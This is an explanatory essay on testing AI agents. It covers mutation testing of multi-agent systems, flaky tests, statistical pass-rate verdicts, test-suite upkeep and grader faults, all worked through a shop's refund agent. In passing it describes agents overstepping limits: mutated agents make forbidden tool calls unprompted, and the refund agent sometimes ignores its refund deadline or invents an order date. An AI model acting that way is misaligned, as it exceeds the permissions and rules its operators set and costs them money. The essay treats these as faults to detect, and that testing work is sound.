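Mutation testing can quickly become time-consuming. If a suite takes one minute and a tool makes 1,000 mutants, running the whole suite on each of them takes almost 17 hours. People then have to read the surviving mutants, many of which aren't worth a test. For instance, a mutant might change the wording of a message in the refund tool's log. A test for the exact wording would protect nothing that matters and would fail whenever someone improved the message.

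Google's *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* measures the burden of such "unproductive" mutants and concludes that killing every mutant is "neither practical nor desirable". Goran Petrović and his colleagues made the method usable there by showing developers a few mutants during code review, when another developer reads a change before it is merged. Their tool changes only lines that the developer just edited and that a test already executes, and it skips code such as logging. The developer sees a specific fault that no test would catch, in code she is still thinking about, and can add a test or dismiss the fault.

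Google's records of almost 15 million mutants suggest that this works. Developers who used the tool wrote more tests, and over time fewer of their mutants survived. Past high-priority bugs in the records were also coupled to mutants. If the tool had checked the changes that introduced these bugs, it would have shown a surviving mutant where a better test could have stopped the bug. Other differences between the developers may explain part of the extra testing, but the result for past bugs doesn't depend on how developers behaved.

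Another way to avoid useless mutants is to choose the kind of fault first. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), creating mutants that faithfully represent important kinds of real faults is an open problem, though there has been some progress with language models trained on code. In one experiment on security bugs, 17% of the generated mutants failed the same tests as 89% of the real vulnerabilities did, so most of the mutants were not good imitations.

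Meta's ACH system has a language model write mutants for a chosen class of faults, then write tests that kill them. Another model tries to filter out equivalent mutants. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that 51% of the tests ACH produced also increased coverage. The other 49% each catch a fault that the old tests missed, but an earlier Meta tool, TestGen-LLM, would have discarded them because it kept only generated tests that executed new code.

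The shop could use both ideas on the refund tool's code. A model could write mutants that pay a refund twice or send it to the wrong card, and before merging a change to the payment code, a programmer could see one or two mutants that the tests missed. The agent's random behaviour doesn't interfere, because the tests of this code give the same result every time.

### Planting faults between agents

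Kahani and Bagherzadeh apply mutation testing to systems of several agents. They change the map of the system, which lists its agents, their tools, the handoffs between them and the combinations of agent and tool that the system forbids. They define 14 kinds of fault:

| What they change | Deliberate faults |
|---|---|
| Handoffs | Remove one, send it to another agent, reverse it, or add an unwanted one |
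| Tools | Take one away from an agent, replace it with another, make it return errors or malformed data, or rename it |
| Restrictions | Remove one, turn one into a permission, or forbid a tool that the agent needs |
| Agents and instructions | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or clear an agent's instructions |

The small airline system from the discussion of test selection, with agents for common questions and seat bookings, yields 35 mutants. In one, the agent for common questions is now allowed to change seat bookings.

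Testers can no longer look for a single wrong output to detect a mutant, so Kahani and Bagherzadeh use three criteria for killing one. The structural criterion compares which tools the agents used, which handoffs they made and which forbidden calls the system blocked. The outcome criterion compares the order of those steps and whether the agent completed the task or said it couldn't. The safety criterion checks whether an agent succeeded in using a tool that the original system forbids it to use.

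Each test runs three times on the original and three times on the mutant. Under the first two criteria, a test kills the mutant if at least two of the three mutant runs differ from what the original usually does. Under the safety criterion, the forbidden call has to succeed in at least two runs.

The experiment covers ten systems built with OpenAI's software for agents, with 49 agents and 47 tools in total. The 14 rules produce 1,873 mutants, and a limit on the number of each kind reduces them to 1,084. With the repeated trials, the experiment took 29,601 agent runs. It compares four suites:

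- The full suite has one test for everything on the map, including an attempt to provoke every forbidden tool call.
- The developer suite covers agents within two handoffs of the starting point, and imitates the quick checks that a developer might write.
- The task-success suite has one test that reaches each agent and one that uses a tool of each agent, if it has any.
- The random suite is a 10% sample of the full suite.

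| Suite | Structural score | Outcome score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Developer | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task-success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |

The task-success suite caught about half of the 177 mutants that could lead to a forbidden call. The airline system shows why it missed the rest. If someone accidentally gives the agent for common questions permission to change bookings, it can still answer questions about baggage, so a test about baggage passes. The fault shows up only if the agent changes a booking without being asked or if a test pushes it to try.

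Scores also depended on which tools a suite exercised. Under the outcome criterion, the developer suite caught 73% of the mutants that made a tool return errors or malformed data, while the task-success suite caught 26%. Both suites missed most of the mutants that cleared an agent's instructions, with the developer suite catching 38% and the task-success suite 32%.

### How much the scores show

Kahani and Bagherzadeh count only mutants that at least one relevant test in the full suite kills, so the full suite must score 1.000, and that score does not measure how good the suite is. They acknowledge this and use the score as a reference point. Under the structural criterion, this rule excludes 101 of the 1,084 mutants. Some of these may be equivalent to the original, and others may be faults that the full suite missed. If all of them were real faults, the full suite would score 0.907 and the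 developer suite about 0.65.

The suites in this comparison also differ in size, a problem that Papadakis and colleagues found in earlier research. The full suite has 403 tests, the random one has about 40 and the task-success one has at most 98, so some of the gap must come from size alone. To show that covering the map is a better way to choose tests, the researchers would have to compare suites of equal size.

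The smaller suites are also stand-ins that weren't collected from teams that build agents. A real task-success suite might contain dozens of requests for each agent, some of which could accidentally lead to a forbidden tool call, or it might contain fewer requests than this one. The 0.503 figure is a good reason to be wary of suites that test only whether each agent can do its job, but it doesn't measure how much teams usually miss.

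Kahani and Bagherzadeh also give conflicting accounts of the restriction mutants. They write that removing a restriction leaves the tool "uncallable", because the mutant doesn't add a permission. But they explain the suites' low scores on this mutant, between 0.19 and 0.28, by saying that it "adds capability without causing an immediate failure". None of the 126 restriction mutants produced a successful forbidden call, which fits the first account. If that account is right, a suite that misses one of these mutants has probably missed only a change in how the system records or refuses the call, and the low scores aren't evidence of missed security holes.

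The safety scores avoid this problem because all 177 mutants they are based on led to a real forbidden call. Of these mutants, 116 turned a restriction into a permission and 61 gave an agent the wrong tool.

The most serious omission concerns chance. An agent may choose different tools or handoffs when nobody has changed anything, so an unchanged system could also count as a mutant and be "killed". The paper says that it reports how often kills happen by chance, but it gives no figure. Three runs and a majority vote reduce the problem without removing it. If a share $q$ of the unchanged system's runs differ from its usual behaviour, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least two out of three differ is

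$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3.$$

That is for one test, and the researchers ran several on each mutant, about nine on average based on the total number of runs.

| Unusual runs of the unchanged system | Killed by one test | Killed by at least one of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 23% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 63% |

Chance kills would also make the smaller suites look worse. If a mutant is equivalent to the original but one of its nine tests kills it by chance, the researchers count it as a detectable fault. A suite without that test then appears to have missed a fault.

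To settle how much this matters, the researchers could add a control in which they run the unchanged systems again, treat them as mutants and report how many the full suite kills. Running all 403 tests three more times would add 1,209 test runs, about 4% of what the experiment already used. Any team that plants faults in an agent should include this control.

Comparison with an unchanged copy matters least for the safety criterion, because the original system blocks every forbidden call and an unchanged copy can't make one succeed by chance. The finding about forbidden calls is therefore the most reliable of the three, although the exact percentages may not generalize. Kahani and Bagherzadeh used GPT-4.1-mini both to write the test requests and to run the agents. A stronger model might attempt fewer unprompted forbidden calls, which would make these faults harder to detect with an ordinary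 suite.

A team can test permissions without waiting for the agent to misbehave. An ordinary test can call the booking tool as the agent that handles common questions and check that the system refuses. Comparing the old and new permission lists would also show the change before anyone runs a trial. The agent tests are more useful for faults that don't appear in any list, such as swapped instructions.

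The majority vote is also unlikely to catch rare faults. If a mutant made an agent pay late refunds in 5% of trials, as the refund agent does, the fault would appear in at least two of three trials only 0.7% of the time.

### Changing prompts, models and context

Bhardwaj proposes 12 kinds of mutant for a single agent, in four groups:

- Prompt mutants replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, add irrelevant text or delete an instruction.
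- Tool mutants remove a tool, change the order in which the model sees the tools, or put misleading information in a tool's description.
- Model mutants replace the model with a similar one or with an older or weaker one.
- Context mutants cut off part of the input, add irrelevant documents or reorder the documents.

He replaces the majority vote with a statistical comparison. A mutant counts as killed if a test's verdict changes, the pass rate changes significantly, or the agent's outputs or steps follow a different pattern.

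This deals with chance better than three runs do, but it makes a kill harder to interpret. Bhardwaj notes that a synonym shouldn't change what a well-built agent does. If a synonym mutant survives, the agent may be robust or the tests may be weak, and the score doesn't show which. A new model that writes longer replies and takes different steps would count as killed under his third condition, even if it handled every refund correctly and no test failed. It would also count as killed if it did better than the old model, because the rule covers changes in the pass rate in either direction. A team that wants to check its regression tests should count a mutant as killed only when results on a test it cares about get worse.

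Bhardwaj gives a formula that links the mutation score to the chance of catching a real regression. If a suite's score is $\tau$ and a regression has an effect of size $\delta$, he puts that chance at no less than

$$\tau\left(1 - e^{-\delta/\delta_0}\right),$$

where $\delta_0$ depends on the average effect of a single mutant. For a score of 0.8 and a regression with $\delta = \delta_0$, the formula gives about 51%. But the proof assumes the coupling effect, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has confirmed it for agents on a large scale. The results of his experiments include no mutation score for any suite, and he was still preparing the experiments with deliberate regressions when he published the report.

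There is reason to doubt that the assumption holds for prompts. In ordinary code, a complex fault is roughly several simple ones combined, so a test that detects the simple faults has a good chance of detecting the complex one. Prompts are harder to divide into independent parts. In the *CASPER* experiment, one edit to the instructions for handing in work made a coding agent worse in more than half of its groups of tasks. Removing two instructions might also cause trouble even when removing either one alone is harmless, for example if either is enough to remind the agent of the refund deadline.

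Cost is another obstacle. Running the six refund cases 59 times each on 12 mutants takes 4,248 trials, which would cost $127 at 3 cents a trial or $21,240 at $5. Bhardwaj estimates that a team could save 85% by using only 30% of the kinds of mutant and halving the trials by stopping each comparison as soon as the result is clear. Subtle mutants would still be expensive to detect. If deleting a sentence lowers the pass rate on one task from 95% to 90%, the team needs about 220 trials of that task to detect the drop reliably, even if it knows the old rate exactly.

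### Mutants for the refund agent

The shop could instead choose a few mutants by hand, each of which breaks something that a particular case is supposed to protect. Anthropic has tested its own prompts in a related way, by removing lines one at a time. For the refund agent, the changes might be:

| Change to the prompt | Case that should start failing |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30-day limit | 41 days old, no illness |
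| Change "30 days" to "29 days" | 30 days old, illness |
| Change "30 days" to "31 days" | 31 days old, illness |
| Add "be flexible with customers who have been ill" | 41 days old, illness |
| Add "refuse refunds to customers who mention an illness" | 12 days old, illness |
| Delete "never give out another customer's address" | None of them |

The last mutant would survive because none of the six cases concerns addresses. Without running a trial, the team has found a rule in its prompt that no test checks. Writing down in advance which case should fail is useful even if a team never runs the mutants.

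Large faults like these need few trials. If a mutant makes the agent fail half the time in the case that should catch it, and the team counts it as killed when at least two of five trials fail, the team would catch it 81% of the time. An unchanged agent that fails 5% of its trials would reach two failures about 2% of the time. Running all six cases five times on each of the six mutants takes 180 trials, which would cost $5.40 at $0.03 per trial or $900 at $5 per trial. Another 30 trials of the unchanged agent would serve as the control.

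If an expected failure doesn't appear, the team should read the conversations before deciding the test is at fault. The refund tool may be blocking the late refund, so the failure appears only in what the agent promises. Or the model may behave the same way without the instruction. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's experiment, 10 of the 47 mutants with cleared instructions produced no detectable difference in any relevant test under the outcome criterion. Those instructions may have been redundant, or the tests may have been too weak to detect their effect.

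### Failures that nobody edited into the system

All these methods change the system and keep the tests the same. They imitate a developer's mistakes well, such as deleting a handoff or loosening a permission. They can also imitate some changes made by others. Making a tool return malformed data is much like a delivery company renaming its status codes. Swapping in a weaker model roughly imitates a provider's unannounced update, though a real update may improve most tasks and harm a few.

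But the refund agent had its original fault before anyone edited anything. The prompt stated the deadline correctly, and the model still ignored it for some customers who had been ill. The user who wanted shoes like LeBron James's made a request that the system's developers hadn't thought of. In such cases the agent stays the same and the input is new, whereas a mutant changes the program and is tested on the same inputs.

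How much this matters depends on how many of an agent's failures start with an edit. None of these experiments compares its mutants with a collection of real agent failures, as Just and colleagues did for ordinary code. Researchers could do so by taking failures that teams have reproduced and fixed, adding the test for each one to the suite that existed at the time, and checking whether the larger suite kills more mutants. This would require no new theory, but it would need many trials per test and an unchanged copy of the agent as a control.

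Until someone does this, teams can follow Meta's approach and derive mutants from failures they have already seen. One example is the added sentence about being flexible with ill customers. A language model could write ten other sentences that might make the agent too generous, and the team could check whether its illness cases catch them. These faults would be close to the original but cause failures more often, so the team could test its cases and grader with fewer trials. However, Andrews found that faults people planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones, so sentences written to break an agent may be easier or harder to detect than faults that arise on their own.

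Even a good set of mutants can't add a customer situation that nobody thought to test. If every late request in the suite mentions a flu, the mutant with the instruction to be flexible will fail those tests and raise the mutation score, but the team still won't know what the agent does when a customer mentions the hospital car park.

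## Tests that pass and fail without any change

Chance has complicated every practice discussed so far, from reproducing a failure to planting one. Software teams had this problem long before agents existed, in the form of flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same version of the software. Most of what teams know about handling chance comes from dealing with these tests.

### Where flakiness comes from

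*An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) examines 201 code changes that repaired flaky tests in 51 open-source projects. The researchers identified the cause in 161 of them. In 74 of those, the test started another process and didn't wait properly for it to finish. One test for the database HBase started a server, waited two seconds and checked that it was running, so the test failed whenever the server was slow. The developers changed the test to wait up to three minutes for the server to respond.

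In another 32 cases, parts of the program ran at the same time and interfered with each other. In 19, the result depended on the order of the tests, usually because one test left something behind that affected the next. Only four cases came from random numbers. Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) found that failing to wait properly was also the most common cause at Microsoft.

A flaky test can expose a real bug in the program. In Luo's sample, 24% of the repairs changed the program itself, and 94% of those fixed a real bug, so more than a fifth of the flaky tests had exposed one. Suppose the shop's refund tool pays twice if two requests for the same order arrive at almost the same moment. A test that sends two requests together might fail only once in 50 runs, but that failure would be correct because the tool did pay twice in that run.

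### Why most new failures at Google came from flaky tests

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. This share can be so high, even though only 1.5% of runs are flaky, because real breakages are even less common.

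Luo and colleagues give a much lower figure for Google, where flaky tests caused 4.56% of daily test failures. Their figure is a share of all failures rather than of changes from pass to fail. When a code change breaks a test, it fails on every run until someone fixes it, which adds many failures to the daily count but only one change from pass to fail.

Micco calculates that a project with 1,000 tests would have about 15 flaky failures in each full run. If the failures were independent, all 1,000 tests would pass about once in 4 million runs. But *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75% of flaky tests fail in clusters with a shared cause, and that the average cluster contains 13.5 tests. Clean runs are therefore more common than they would be if failures were independent, and fixing one cause can repair a dozen tests.

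### Rerun, quarantine, repair or score

The most common remedy is to run a failed test again. Google lets developers mark a test as flaky, and then reports a failure only if the test fails three times in a row. Micco points out that a 15-minute test then takes 45 minutes to reveal a real breakage, and that developers have little reason to repair a test they have marked. Reruns also use between 2% and 16% of Google's testing compute, according to Micco's slides *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google*.

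Google can also quarantine a test, which stops it from blocking releases and sends a developer a request to repair it. Releases are then no longer blocked by the test's false alarms, but they are not blocked by any real failures it detects either. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a study of nine months of failures in Google's Chromium browser project, which found that ignoring all failures of flaky tests would have missed 76% of the real regressions.

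Repairing a flaky test is the best outcome, but developers don't always find the cause. *Non Flaky and Nearly Optimal Time based Treatment* studied 49 flaky web tests with waiting problems and found that developers adjusted the waiting time in 31 cases, even when the underlying cause was something else. At Google, new flaky tests appeared about as fast as engineers fixed old ones.

The remaining option is to measure how flaky each test is. Google estimates this from the test's past failures, and another tool looks for changes in the rate and tries to find the code change responsible. If a test's failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, something has probably got worse, even though most runs still pass. Teams working on agents need to detect the same kind of change.

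Harman and O'Hearn (2018), in *From Start-ups to Scale-ups*, proposed assuming that all tests are flaky. A team that accepts this no longer has to sort its tests into reliable and unreliable ones, and instead asks how strong the evidence from each result is.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives researchers the same advice, but separates two kinds of flakiness. In the first, repeated results are independent and have the same probability each time. In the second, results depend on something left over from earlier runs, and the remedy is to start every run from exactly the same state. For the refund agent, three failures scattered over 59 trials are consistent with a 5% failure rate, while three in a row are a reason to check first whether the order database was down.

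### Finding the guilty change

Google tests changes in batches, so when a test breaks, it has to search the batch for the change responsible. The usual method is bisection, in which a program tests a version halfway through the batch and uses the result to choose which half to search next. One flaky failure can make it choose the wrong half.

Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, describe a search that keeps a probability for every suspect, including the possibility that no change is to blame. After each run, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

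$$P(C_j \mid \text{result}) = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid C_j)\,P(C_j)}{P(\text{result})},$$

where $C_j$ means that change $j$ broke the test. If the tested version includes change $j$, the method assumes that the test must fail. If it doesn't, the test fails only by chance, at its estimated flake rate.

Suppose a batch contains four changes, the test has a flake rate of 10%, and all five explanations start out equally likely. The program now tests the version with only the first two changes.

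| Explanation | At the start | After one failure | After two failures | After one pass instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 or 2 | 40% | 87% | 98.5% | 0% |
| Change 3 or 4 | 40% | 9% | 1% | 67% |
| No change, only chance | 20% | 4% | 0.5% | 33% |

Bisection would have ruled out changes 3 and 4 after the first failure. The Bayesian search keeps them as unlikely candidates and can return to them if later results implicate them. Google's production version also starts with better estimates than equal probabilities. It assigns higher probabilities to changes to files close to the test in the dependency graph, and takes into account how often the test's past failures were flaky.

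The researchers compared the methods on 13,600 failures, about 40% of which were flaky. When a change had caused the failure, plain bisection found it about 96.1% of the time and the Bayesian search about 97.5%. The improvement was much larger when no change had caused the failure. These cases came from Google's production system, which already used the Bayesian search, so the comparison may slightly favour it.

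Kondareddy and colleagues report that people later checked more than 250 of the system's conclusions by hand and found 5 wrong. Even so, Google automatically undoes a change only if it breaks at least 10 test targets.

The method assumes that a version that passes has no fault, which is why one pass in the table clears changes 1 and 2. This assumption doesn't hold for the refund agent. Suppose one of four prompt edits introduced the 5% fault, and the agent never made this mistake before. A version with the fault still passes 95% of its trials, so one pass after the second edit only lowers the probability that edit 1 or 2 is to blame from 40% to 39%. Lowering it to 3% takes 59 passes in a row. But a single failure would show that edit 1 or 2 introduced the fault, because a version without it would never have failed.

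Bayes' rule can handle this if the team replaces the assumption about passes with the agent's actual pass rates, but the search will take many more trials. If even the oldest version now fails, the team should look for a cause outside its edits, such as an update to the hosted model.

### When the variation is the failure

In ordinary software, a flaky test usually gives different results even though the software behaves the same way each time. The HBase server started correctly every time, and the fault was in the time the test allowed for startup. With an agent, the variation may be the failure. When the refund agent pays one late request in 20, the test is working correctly when it fails on that request, and the same response to a customer would cost the shop money.

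Bugs like the double payment show that software has such cases too, so the difference is one of degree, but it still affects which remedies make sense. Under Google's rule of three failures in a row, the refund fault would be reported once in 8,000 attempts. Quarantine would remove the illness task from the release decision because it both passes and fails on the same version.

Anthropic's guide to evals gives names to two ways of counting repeated trials. With $p$ as the agent's pass rate on one task and $k$ as the number of independent trials,

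$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent passes a task 70% of the time, its pass@k over three trials is 97.3% and its pass^k is 34.3%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as a coding agent that proposes several solutions, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time.

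Rerunning a failed test until it passes is a poor way to detect a regression because it amounts to using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs passes. If the agent's pass rate falls from 90% to 70%, pass@3 falls only from 99.9% to 97.3%, whereas pass^3, the chance that all three runs pass, falls from 72.9% to 34.3%.

Requiring every trial to pass becomes impractical as the suite grows. If an agent has 50 tasks and passes each 98% of the time, all 50 pass in only 36% of runs. A team that required them all to pass would block nearly two out of three releases of an unchanged agent. Allowing two retries per task would let almost every release through, including most of those in which one task's pass rate had fallen to 70%.

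A team can still discard some failed trials. If the test computer ran out of memory before the agent started, a rerun is reasonable. The team should write down the acceptable reasons for discarding a trial in advance, and none of them should depend on what the agent decided. A slow order lookup isn't an acceptable reason, because real customers will encounter slow lookups too, and an agent that responds to one by inventing an order date has failed.

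### A verdict that can be inconclusive

Bhardwaj's tool, AgentAssay, avoids both extremes by estimating the pass rate and admitting when the estimate is too rough. The team chooses a minimum pass rate, $\theta$. After $n$ trials with an observed pass rate of $\hat p$, the tool calculates a range of plausible true rates, known as the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

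where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The test passes if the whole range is at or above $\theta$, fails if the whole range is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. For a refund task with $\theta$ set at 99%, this gives:

| Trials passed | Plausible pass rates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 59 of 59 | 94% to 100% | Inconclusive |
| 57 of 59 | 88% to 99.1% | Inconclusive |
| 56 of 59 | 86% to 98.3% | Fail |
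| 381 of 381 | 99% to 100% | Pass |

Three failures are enough to reject the agent, while approving it takes more than 59 clean trials. This can delay a release, but the uncertainty exists whether or not the tool reports it. A suite is "inconclusive" if any task is inconclusive and none fails, so a team with 50 tasks and few trials will often get that verdict. The team should decide beforehand whether it will then run more trials or accept the risk.

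Bhardwaj uses another rule to compare two versions. A regression counts as a failure only if it is statistically significant and the observed drop is at least $\delta$, the smallest drop that matters to the team. The earlier example, with 19 passes out of 20 before an edit and 17 after, would be inconclusive.

Bhardwaj's examples set $\delta$ to 10 percentage points. At that setting, a fall from 100% to 95% on the illness task would almost never count as a failure, however many trials the team ran, because the observed drop would be too small. The shop would need a much lower $\delta$ for wrongful refunds than for, say, a slightly curt reply.

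The grader can also vary. If the agent handles 99% of conversations well but a model grader wrongly rejects 3% of the good ones, the measured pass rate will be about 96%. Bhardwaj recommends checking results with code where possible and averaging several grades where a model has to judge.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

AgentAssay's sequential test uses a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a 99% pass rate from a 95% one, with a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a faulty one. After $s$ passes and $f$ failures, the running score is

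$$\Lambda = s\ln\frac{0.95}{0.99} + f\ln\frac{0.05}{0.01} \approx -0.041s + 1.609f.$$

The test ends with a pass when the score falls to −2.25 and with a fail when it rises to 2.89, limits set by the chosen risks. An agent that never fails passes after 55 trials, and each failure delays a pass by about 40 trials. Two failures in the first nine trials end the test with a fail. A fixed-length test with the same risks would take about 123 trials.

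Checking results as they arrive is safe here because the limits account for repeated checking. A team that instead runs an ordinary significance test after every trial and stops at the first good result will approve faulty agents more often than it intends.

### The evidence for AgentAssay

Bhardwaj spent $227 on 7,605 trials, which covered five models and three kinds of agent, for online shopping, customer support and writing code. He is the report's only author, and the experiments support his main claims less well than a reader would expect from the headline numbers.

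In the comparison of testing methods, the agents passed every trial and no version got worse. The sequential test therefore always stopped after about 22 trials instead of 100, which explains the 78% saving. An unbroken series of passes is close to the best case for this method. When the agent's true pass rate equals one of the two values the test compares, the paper's formulas give a saving of roughly half.

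The comparison also includes "behavioral fingerprints", which summarise how an agent worked, including its output length and the steps it took. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour, while pass-or-fail testing had none. But there was no drop in the pass rate for pass-or-fail testing to detect. Without a known regression, the experiment can't show whether a fingerprint alarm would have indicated a real problem. The 86% comes from a table in the paper, but a figure caption gives 79%.

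The claimed saving of 100% comes from reanalysing recorded runs that someone has already paid for. A team that thinks of a new check could, for example, search last month's conversations for late refunds without running the agent again. But old recordings don't show how the agent behaves with a new prompt, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that a new version needs new runs.

The trials were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens (pieces of words) depending on the model, and Bhardwaj didn't test agents that take hundreds of steps. The statistical methods are sound and much older than agents, so a team can use them without relying on these results. But the team has to keep its trials independent. Some providers store responses and reuse them for identical inputs, so 59 trials may contain far fewer than 59 separate decisions.

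### Would a deterministic model help?

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the randomness, so engineers who do this still need to measure it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a busy server, the order can depend on how many other requests the model is processing. A tiny difference may change one word, which then changes the rest of the reply.

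Engineers can fix the order of these calculations, usually with some loss of speed. If the shop's provider did this and the tools always returned the same data, every trial of one saved conversation would end the same way. A developer could then replay a failure as often as she liked, which would make debugging easier.

Making the agent deterministic wouldn't remove the fault. An agent that used to fail 5% of the time on each conversation might now fail every time on 5% of the conversations. If the team's one test conversation was among the other 95%, it would pass in every trial, and the team would conclude that the agent never pays late refunds. But the agent might still pay one to a customer who wrote "I've been poorly" where the test conversation has "I've been ill".

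Prompt edits would also become harder to judge. Any edit changes the model's input, so it can change which wordings fail without changing how many do. If each of 50 tasks fails on 5% of wordings and an irrelevant edit randomly reshuffles which wordings fail, an average of 2.4 tasks would go from pass to fail. These failures would repeat on every rerun and look like regressions.

The team would therefore still need many trials, but would have to vary the conversation each time. It could run 59 versions once each, keeping the order date and the request the same but changing how the customer describes the illness. Bhardwaj suggests a check called a metamorphic relation, which compares the results of related inputs. If the agent refuses a refund in one wording and grants it in another, the team knows that at least one answer is wrong, even if it doesn't know which. This comparison also works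 on tasks where nobody has written down the right answer, as long as someone checks that the new wordings ask for the same thing.

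## Keeping a test suite correct and affordable over years

A test can fail because it is out of date, not only because of chance or a fault in the agent. If the shop extends its refund period, a test written for the old period will fail even though the agent is following the shop's rules. Someone then has to decide whether to repair the test or delete it. Software teams have been making this decision for decades, and researchers have counted how often they chose each option.

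### How ordinary suites age

*Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution* (Pinto, Sinha and Orso, 2012) followed six open-source Java programs through 88 versions and 17,427 test changes. About 56% of the changes added a test, 29% modified one and 15% deleted one. Only 6% repaired a broken test. When a test stopped working in a new version, developers deleted it more often (1,594 times) than they repaired it (1,121 times).

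Most of these deletions were sensible. Over 92% of the deleted failing tests didn't compile against the new version, usually because they called functions that no longer existed. The researchers read 30 of the others and found them all obsolete. For example, a chart library had treated every year before 1900 as invalid, and a test checked that nothing came before 1900. The next version accepted earlier years, which made the test wrong.

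Developers also deleted 947 tests that would still have passed. In three-quarters of these cases, the remaining tests covered just as many branches, and Pinto and colleagues think developers had mostly moved or renamed the deleted tests. Coverage fell in the other quarter. The researchers had no firm explanation for this, so some of those suites may have lost useful tests.

The study compares official releases, which can be months apart, so it probably misses some repairs. The researchers also looked at 17 internal builds of one program, PMD. Repairs made up about 20% of the test changes between those builds, compared with 9% between PMD's releases.

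Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017), in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, asked how often a failing test was itself at fault. In 61 Java projects that used the same continuous integration service, they looked for cases where the tests passed, failed once and passed again. They reran each failing build three times and removed those with mixed results, which left 815 failures. Developers fixed 58.7% of these by changing only the program, 19.3% by changing only the tests, and 22% by changing both.

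The paper's main result is that wrong or outdated tests caused 26% of non-flaky failures. The researchers used a rough method to estimate this, dividing the mixed cases according to how many lines had changed in each kind of file. The true share could be from 19% to 41%, depending on what caused the mixed cases.

Some flaky failures probably remain in the data too, because the researchers counted a build as non-flaky if it passed all three reruns. A test that fails 10% of the time would pass all three 73% of the time. If the developer's next edit happened to change the program, the researchers would have counted the flaky failure as a bug found and fixed. The share of failures that exposed real bugs may therefore be lower than the reported 74%.

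One company removed its automated tests because they were too expensive to maintain, according to a survey by Kasurinen and co-authors that Labuschagne and colleagues cite. They also cite Grechanik and co-authors, who found that simple changes to a program could require maintenance on 30% to 70% of its test scripts. Developers often threw the scripts away and hurriedly wrote new ones with faulty logic. At Microsoft, one version of the Dynamics business software had 4.8 million lines of regression tests for 5.5 million lines of product code. About 9% of test cases failed in each run, but nobody reported how many of those failures were real defects.

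In *Empirically Detecting False Test Alarms Using Association Rules*, Herzig and Nagappan tried to identify Microsoft's false alarms automatically. Testing Windows requires a complicated set of machines and services, and a test can fail because one of them has a problem. Their method looks for combinations of failed test steps that have indicated false alarms before. For example, if the same two steps have failed together many times, always because of a network problem, the next such failure is probably a false alarm too.

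The refund team could use this method for a test database that keeps crashing. But if the program learned to dismiss every failure with a slow order lookup, it would also hide the trials in which the agent handled the delay badly.

### Brittle tests and tool calls

A brittle test fails when the implementation changes, even if the behaviour stays the same. Suppose a test of the refund tool checks that the code calls a function named "countDays". If a programmer renames the function, the test fails although every customer still gets the right refund. A test that requests a refund for a 31-day-old order and checks that no money moves would still pass.

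The agent version of this mistake is a test that requires an exact sequence of tool calls. The team might expect the agent to look up the order, then the refund policy, then reply, but another model might read the policy first and reach the same correct refusal. Anthropic found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author didn't anticipate. It recommends grading what the agent produced instead of the steps it took.

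Agents make the problem worse because their path can change even when nobody has edited anything. If the refund agent follows the expected sequence in 90% of trials and handles the rest equally well in a different order, all five trials of a test will match the sequence only 59% of the time, so the test is flaky as well as brittle. After the team switches models, dozens of these tests might fail together. The team would then be tempted to accept all the new sequences at once, including any in which the agent skipped an important step.

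Some checks on tool calls are still necessary. If the shop requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before paying a refund, the shop's records may look the same whether or not the agent did so. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites similar evidence from ordinary software. In that research, some tests checked which calls a program made to a stand-in for another component, and other kinds of check missed half of the defects those tests found.

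The team can avoid most of the brittleness by testing only the part of the sequence that the shop's rules require. For example, a test can check that the agent verifies identity before any payment, but let it look up the order and the policy at any point.

### Faults in the grading

An agent can also fail a test because the grading is wrong. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After the team fixed these faults and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 53-point rise came from the harness.

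Other benchmarks have had similar problems. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that in some of its tasks, agents were instructed to reach a certain score but got credit only for exceeding it. Models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. In Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on technical computer tasks, an audit found that a task might require a script without specifying where to save it, even though the grader checked only one location.

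A grading fault doesn't always spoil a regression check. If the grader wrongly rejects the same answers from the old and new versions, the difference between their scores may still be informative. But if the new version only writes more decimal places than the old one, the faulty CORE-Bench grader would make it appear better at reproducing research.

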